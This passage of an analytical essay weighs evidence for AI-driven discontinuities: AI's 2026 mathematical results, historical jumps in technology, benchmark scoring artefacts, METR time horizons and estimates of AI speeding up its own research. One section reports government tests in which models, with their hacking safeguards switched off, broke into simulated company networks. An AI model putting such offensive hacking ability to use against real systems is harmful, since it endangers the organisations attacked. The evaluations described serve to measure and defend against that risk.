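They also disagreed about what past one-time improvements imply for future growth. Vinding, following Gordon, argued that many of the great improvements of the twentieth century cannot recur, and considered this modest evidence against a growth explosion. The reader objected that someone could have made the same argument around the year 0, after the great gains from farming, cities and trade, and would have been wrong because many more people later searched for new ideas. Vinding answered that people in the year 0 had not recently reached physical limits, as people since have with the speed of messages, and had not then seen growth slow over three doublings.

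The slowdown is the stronger half of that answer, since a list of technologies near their limits has the same selection problem as Gordon's examples. The reader agreed that slowing growth and the falling number of innovations per person were real evidence for Vinding's argument. But we can't tell directly from any past period whether that trend would continue once machines could do the work of researchers.

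Another reader suggested that demand could also be a bottleneck, because even if AI could make almost anything, people would still have to decide what they wanted and would take time to adopt new products. This might slow sales of consumer goods, but it would do less to slow a company or government that already knew it wanted more chips or weapons.

In March 2023, Vinding also predicted that progress in large AI models would slow within a few years, because training costs were rising too fast, computer memory was not keeping up with processors, and developers were running out of high-quality text. He thought it less than 10 percent likely that the American or world economy would more than double by 2027. The world economy has indeed kept growing at about 3 percent a year, but AI has continued to improve very quickly. Fast progress in AI alongside ordinary growth is what one would expect under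 Model 2. It does not yet refute Model 1, in which growth explodes only after machines surpass people in the skills that most limit growth.

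## Whether AI's discoveries answer old questions or open new fields (from 2020)

Vinding's clearest examples of firsts come from science, where AI systems have now also made discoveries. Researchers can make a discovery by answering an existing question, as Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s when he proved Fermat's last theorem, stated in 1637. They can also ask a fruitful new question, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1859 with a conjecture about prime numbers that occupied number theorists for more than 160 years. Or they can introduce a concept that reorganises a field, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection.

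A new concept of that kind is closest to what Vinding means by a zero-to-one step, while answering a question with existing concepts is closer to Kuhn's normal science. But an old question can also lead to a new concept. Around 1830 Évariste Galois worked out which equations people can solve using only arithmetic and roots, a centuries-old problem. To do so he introduced groups, which describe symmetries and are now basic to much of mathematics and physics. To tell whether an AI result is like Galois's, we have to look at what the proof contains as well as who asked the question.

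### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids fully determines the shape. Biologists then spent decades trying to calculate the shape from the order, but a typical chain has far too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all.

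In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It had learned from more than 100,000 shapes that people had already worked out by experiment. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, writes that the team released predictions for over 200 million proteins and that more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. (He is a senior executive at Google, which owns DeepMind.)

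AlphaFold answered a question that people had already posed, without a new concept in biology. It predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. Its wider importance is as a tool, like the microscopes in Mokyr's argument. People had also posed the reverse problem of designing a protein that will attach to a chosen target. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers, worked on this problem. According to Manyika, AI raised the success rate of such designs by orders of magnitude.

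### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. On a grid of whole-number points, nearly every point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking that grid to a fifth of its size reduces those distances to 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs.

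Some larger numbers can be written as the sum of two squares in many more ways, and Erdős used this to reach *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*. As *n* grows, *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts believed him.

In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI disproved the conjecture by showing that a fixed gain in the exponent is possible for infinitely many values of *n*. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. Will Sawin then showed, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), that the gain can be about 0.014. This is small, since *n*^0.014 grows only tenfold each time *n* gains about 70 digits, but Erdős had thought no fixed gain was possible.

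The proof builds on his grid. Mathematicians can treat each grid point (*a*, *b*) as a single number, *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which is exactly one unit from zero. Adding it to any point therefore moves that point by one unit, so a system with more numbers of this kind gives more unit distances.

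Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used an endless series of ever larger number systems, in which the same prime splits into more and more mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from each of *f* pairs gives 2^*f* combinations, and enough of these lead to numbers of size 1. The numbers in each system form a regular lattice in many dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points in a limited region and projects them onto a plane, where the unit steps are still one unit long. The number of points and the number of unit steps from a typical point both grow exponentially with *f*, which keeps the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

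The argument works only if the lattices do not spread out too much as the systems grow. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to guarantee this. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace the other main ingredients to earlier work too. Mathematicians had already used such series of number systems to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes. The new step was using them, with no limit on their size, for a question about points on a plane.

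Sawin, one of the nine contributors, explains that people had missed it because the natural method only reproduces Erdős's result in any single number system, however large. That gave no sign that a series of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but he considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

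Timothy Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A hint of *k* bits picks out one of 2^*k* possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the search for someone working without it. He guessed that a few hints would be enough for the model's result, such as to look for a counterexample and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would probably have needed many more, because it brought several surprising ideas into geometry. Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, which would have suggested a major new idea, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample.

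The contributors disagreed about how original the work was. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Arul Shankar thought the work showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Wood was judging in hindsight, and Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But even on Shankar's view, the model had found a surprising use for existing concepts rather than introducing a new one comparable to Galois's groups.

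### A map that doubles back

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to move every point in a space to another point. The conjecture was that if such a formula never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. A spiral ramp in a car park shows why this is not obvious. Seen from above, nearby points on the ramp never cover the same spot, but points on different levels can.

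In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He credited Akhil Mathew with suggesting the question and Claude Fable, an AI system, with work that produced the counterexample, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). The counterexample is a map given by three short formulas, which send (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check it by hand.

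Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that formulas of this size could leave about 1,300 unwanted terms that must all cancel. Each formula has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. He therefore thinks it very unlikely that anyone could have found the map by brute force.

Within days, people had used school algebra to explain why it exists. Multiplying *x* − 1 by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) gives a cubic expression that equals zero at 1, 2 and 3. The cubic alone doesn't show which of these roots came from the first factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the factors change only slightly, so do their roots, and it stays clear which root belongs to which factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible for small changes, as long as the two factors share no root, but not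 overall.

That is nearly a counterexample, but the pairs of factors form a five-dimensional space. Two equations reduce it to three dimensions, and the resulting space turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space with complex numbers as coordinates. Tao had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this equivalence.

The counterexample needed no new concept either, but it led to new mathematics. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) extended it to every higher dimension, with as many points as one likes landing in the same place. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) proves a general theorem that explains the coincidence without coordinates, and notes that Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation one day after the announcement. AI therefore contributed to the understanding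 as well as the answer. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### Paths along a polyhedron

In November 2026 OpenAI released two results about linear programming, the problem of finding the best choice under limits such as a budget or a factory's capacity. The allowed choices form a polyhedron, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best one is at a corner. A standard method for finding it moves along the edges from corner to corner. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether *n* − *d* edges are always enough to connect two corners of a polyhedron with *n* faces in *d* dimensions. They are enough for a cube, which has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, because its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart.

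Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a polyhedron that needed 5 percent more edges. Researchers then asked a weaker question, whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* (such as *n*²*d*) is always enough. OpenAI's model showed that none is. So on some polyhedra, a method that only follows edges can be forced to take an extremely long route. The other result is an algorithm that solves any linear program. The number of arithmetic steps it takes depends on how many variables and limits there are, but not on how many digits the numbers have.

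Both were famous questions, and Huiberts writes that the answers mark "the end of an era". In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports major AI results in every area of mathematics, many related to questions he had posed or studied.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was not a counterexample, so Gowers's reason for relief in May does not apply to it. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a known average rate. Riemann linked the deviations from that rate to the points where a certain function equals zero. He conjectured that all the points that matter are on one line, which would make the deviations about as small as they can be.

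Alpöge and Claude produced the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first sets an upper limit on a weighted count of primes over certain long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually make the count exceed that limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a known symmetry of the function to rule out zeros on the left.

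Setting the ceiling was the hard part. Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar statement with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof uses repeated zeros, such as the double zero of *x*² at 0, which count more than once and so give a tighter limit. The usual way to detect a repeated zero is to differentiate, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing the new argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. The new argument imitates repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain about √*X* links long.

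This substitute for repeated zeros is the best candidate for a new concept among the AI results of 2026. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio pointed out that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A proof can introduce a new concept and still draw on earlier work, as Galois's did.

Nobody can yet say how widely the idea applies, because people do not understand the proof well enough. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, which also leaves out the crucial estimate. The computer has checked the omitted steps in the full proof, so the gaps are in the human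 explanations. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

An earlier result gives further evidence that AI can supply new ideas. Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a different question about the zeros of the zeta function. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. Nobody had asked Claude for this result, though it came in a field where people already knew what they wanted to learn.

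### Refinement or a new ability

By Vinding's definition, most of these results are refinements, since they answer existing questions with concepts mathematicians already had. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it announced the unit distance result, writing that AI can search and verify but that "People choose the problems that matter". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should give people insight they can share and that the AI proofs have not done so.

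Their objection fits the Riemann proof much better than the others. Mathematicians can explain the unit distance proof in a few pages and the Jacobian counterexample in terms of multiplying polynomials. Bloom asked whether the unit distance result had taught anyone something new, and answered "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory matters more to such problems than people had suspected, but it gave geometers no powerful new tool of their own.

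Others think the ability to settle such problems quickly is itself new. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. He adds that until then, one could reasonably have wondered whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

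The two positions are compatible, because one describes the results and the other describes the system that produces them. Before 2026 no AI had solved a famous open problem without human help, so this ability counts as a first under the yes-or-no test. Like the Atlantic flight of 1919, it can also be called a refinement, since earlier systems had solved easier problems. A large number of refinements can still change a field. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. In Mowshowitz's timeline, one of those results was the starting point for the Riemann proof, which Alpöge and Claude completed about six weeks later.

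Yudkowsky's inference is less certain outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment, but most scientific ideas take longer to test, as Reed pointed out. It is also harder to say what makes a question or definition good than what makes a proof correct.

### Who chooses the questions

So far AI has mostly worked on questions that people had already written down. The theoretical computer science and combinatorics in Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), for example, consist largely of named conjectures and better bounds for known problems. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the unit distance paper, observes that AI's best independent mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. People instead choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Gowers does not expect this difference to last, and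 guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

Answers can still affect which questions people study next. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, says the disproof caused "an upsurge in interest", which led him to publish work he had been stuck on since 2021. Sawin tried to extend the new method to two related problems, one about how few different distances a set of points can have and one about unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both. So far, the method has renewed interest in an old field without opening a new one.

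AI could widen the range of questions by pursuing ideas that people dismiss, as it did with unit distances, or narrow it if scientists favour problems that suit AI. In a January 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues compared papers that used AI with those that didn't, among 41 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards subjects with plenty of data. Most of the papers date from before AI could do research by itself, and scientists who adopt a new tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the study is weak evidence about what systems like those of 2026 will do.

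### Training a model on the past

A stricter test would be to train a model only on text from before a great discovery and see whether it could make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed this for general relativity. One could do the same for quantum theory, or for natural selection, using text from before 1858, when Darwin and Wallace first presented it. Both men said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had given them the idea, and the training text could include that essay.

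Later knowledge is hard to keep out of such experiments. It can get into the training text because scanned copies of old books often have modern introductions or the wrong date. The experimenters also know the answer and can give it away in their questions. Someone who asks a model what would follow if light had the same speed for every observer has already supplied one of Einstein's two starting assumptions, which is a very valuable hint in Gowers's terms.

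Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1900 than developers use to train a modern system, so the model would probably reason poorly about everything. Darwin and Wallace also spent years collecting specimens, whereas the model would have only other people's descriptions. No experiment of this kind has settled whether AI can find a concept like natural selection by itself. A convincing success would need a model that reasons well, text with no trace of the discovery, and a prompt that does not reveal which puzzle matters.

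## How sudden gains in AI capability have been (from 2020)

AI could make an enormous jump without finding a concept like natural selection, so a forecaster also needs to know how often technologies jump for any reason. AI Impacts studied this and published its main results in April 2020. It collected suggestions for inventions that might have caused a discontinuity, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each, it looked for historical data on a related measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and compared each new figure with the trend before it. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

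Twenty of the trends had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen had one equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these jumps came from sparse or noisy records, where a surprising value is weak evidence of a real jump. Only ten events caused a large jump that clearly broke with a well-established trend, but 32 percent of the trends had at least one such jump. The group had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so it treats this figure as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

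| Event | What improved | Years ahead of trend | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| Great Eastern, 1850s | Largest ship | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A better cable |
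| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 | A weapon meant to frighten Parisians |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 | New theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 | New source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
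| YBCO, a ceramic, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | New class of material |

Only the bomb and the ceramic superconductor depended on a recent surprise in basic science. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists had thought their best theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and a year later a related one that worked above 90. Most of the other jumps came from applying known science on a new scale or to a new purpose.

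The missile's jump in speed was predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it must gain enough speed early on to cover the whole distance. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires roughly 8,000 miles per hour, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. The first missile that could make the crossing was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets gain speed faster than aeroplanes could have predicted this.

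In an earlier review, AI Impacts had called discontinuities of more than about ten years "rare" and said that it had verified about five. Grace wrote in 2020 that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had inferred that few existed because examples were hard to find, but the group later found many where it wasn't looking for them. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, or 1 percent per decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of its total progress.

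Jumps were also concentrated in measures that nobody was mainly trying to improve. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a discontinuity of a hundred years. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother on the things people are trying to improve.

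Neither of the two AI trends in the collection jumped ahead by as much as ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and that trend covered just two years.

Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, and a forecaster who sees one in AI capability should expect more fast progress to follow.

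### How strict scoring produces a jump

Many AI tests give no credit for partial success, just as the Atlantic speed record counted only aeroplanes that could cross the whole ocean. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described dozens of "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and larger ones had. On their charts, scores stayed near zero, or near the level of guessing, as models grew many times larger, and then climbed steeply. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

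Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that most of these leaps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
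|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column rises by equal amounts. Someone who saw only the right column would think the model had no ability at first and then suddenly acquired it.

When the Stanford researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities had appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also made image-recognition systems seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

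Wei answered that people often care about the strict score, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. He and his colleagues had also warned in their original paper that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. So the dispute was more about which measure mattered than about the facts. A model can improve smoothly and still go from useless to useful within a year, but people who track the smooth measure have a better chance of predicting the change.

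### Two tests that fell in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent on it and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

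The scoring exaggerates this rise, because it divides a person's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. A model that finishes a level in ten times as many moves as a person scores 1 percent, and one that needs an eighth more moves scores 79 percent. The second model is nine times as efficient as the first, but its score is 79 times as high. The real improvement was probably larger than ninefold, though, because the early models also failed to finish many levels.

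The test was eight months old, so there was no earlier trend from which to measure how many years ahead the new scores were. Its designers had also looked for tasks that people found easy and existing models could not do. Scores on any test built that way start near zero, so a steep rise from zero is partly a result of when the test was written.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to break into completely. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. This looks like a sudden jump if only completed attacks are counted, but Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, less than 40 percent more than the next best model's 16.

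AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, whereas their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The test had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. None of this explains the change from no successes to success on every completed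 run.

Tests of the same two models at different levels of difficulty help to explain the AISI result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The rate roughly doubled on medium challenges, from 15 to 30 percent, and on hard ones, from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. These are big gains for one generation, but much smaller than the AISI result suggests by itself.

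### Whether the longer trends bent

The nonprofit METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 percent time horizon, and it can keep rising after models have mastered any one task. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's historical doubling time at about 210 days. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the historical rate, and about six and a half times at the 2025 rate. Greenblatt saw faster progress but no very large jumps.

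AI progress in hacking also sped up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every 8 months, and three months later it revised that to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models then exceeded even the revised estimate.

Tasks that take people twice as long are not always twice as hard for AI, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models had already passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, so the correction makes the faster growth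 of 2025 more impressive.

A forum analyst also checked METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR treats its figures for how long people take to do tasks as exact, though some rest on a few attempts or on guesses. Allowing for this changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is thus better established than the level it has reached. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

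The best evidence of a further speed-up in 2026 comes from internal data that Anthropic let METR study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Progress was measured on an internal version of an index that combines many tests. The results for public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the models Anthropic had not released are included.

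Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The trend probably bent in 2025 and again in 2026, but neither bend was close to a discontinuity. A company that progresses at double speed for a year ends up one year ahead of its old trend, while AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead. At one doubling every 210 days, ten years of growth would multiply the time horizon by about 170,000. A model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed immediately by one that could do tasks requiring 85 years of full-time work. Looking only for discontinuities would therefore miss the change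 in the trend, as it would with land speed records.

### Tests and ordinary work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the picture these tests give. It compares horizons estimated from test scores with data from research work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon OpenAI measured also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend in test scores implied.

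He considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, no system could reach 80 percent on them, however capable it became. That could explain part of the gap, and Naam's figures also leave out Anthropic, which has published less. But other evidence also suggests a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capability. Scores therefore seem to have accelerated more than usefulness has so far.

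### Many refinements in a short time

A shortage of new kinds of ability would not slow any of these trends. Suppose each improvement makes training 10 percent more efficient. A laboratory that finds one a month becomes about 3 times as efficient in a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). If AI systems help it find one a week, it becomes about 140 times as efficient (1.1⁵² ≈ 142). Each improvement is small and a refinement in Vinding's sense, but a rival still finding one a month would need more than four years to make the same gain.

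The difficulty of finding improvements could limit the pace. Suppose a system's first doubling in ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and no number of doublings would take more than five. If each takes 20 percent more time, ten doublings take about 26 years. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

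Thorstad expects the second, and says a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs unusually strong evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the claim, assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that research usually has diminishing returns, as the work on chips and crops showed. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, such as those on energy and the size of transistors.

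His last objection is that ability tends to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Researchers have found that exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. But how strongly this supports him depends on the scale used to measure ability. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. Weather forecasting supports his objection better, because each extra day of reliable forecasts is worth about the same.

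### How strong the feedback is

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have risen quickly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought modelled what would happen once AI systems did all the research on AI software. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would, which would be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

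By September 2026 OpenAI believed it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't grow as fast as measures such as the number of experiments. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results.

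Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress, as METR reported at Anthropic, takes the equivalent of roughly ten times as much research labour. (She works at METR but took no part in the study.) Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI had not sped up, so software progress must have become about two to three times as fast. Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate is higher because ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster.

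Her answer is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If labour had only a third of the weight, researchers would need 8 to 27 times as much of it, compared with only about 3 to 5 times as much if it had two-thirds. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, but the results from programmers in METR's trial are a reason not to rely on such reports. She also writes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is based on about a year of acceleration at one company, and outsiders can see only part of the evidence for it.

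Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a more cautious view of the same findings. He divides the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He thinks the second is somewhat stronger, because extra labour roughly doubled the pace even though the supply of computing power had not accelerated. This rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour achieves very little without more computing power. It leaves open a bottleneck that appears a bit later, which he considers the most plausible version.

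He concludes that the question of whether progress would keep accelerating by itself "still could go either way". Even if progress did not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast. Thorstad's demand for evidence therefore has a partial answer. AI has very probably begun to speed up its own development, but nobody has shown that each round of improvement will make the next one come sooner.

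### An illustrative forecast

Some illustrative numbers show how Vinding's argument affects a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that advanced AI will cause a large discontinuity in some broad measure such as economic output. (A hundred years of growth at 3 percent would be a 19-fold rise.) The historical record allows starting points from about 1 percent per decade for a single trend to 32 percent for a trend that somebody chose because it seemed to have sudden jumps.

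The forecaster then considers how humans surpassed chimpanzees. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds by how many times likelier this evidence would be if a large discontinuity were coming than if it were not. Someone who thinks a small change in brains caused the leap might multiply by 3, making the odds 3 to 9 and raising the chance to 25 percent. If Vinding persuades them that the leap came from slowly accumulating culture, they might multiply by only 1.2, which makes the odds 1.2 to 9, or a chance of about 12 percent.

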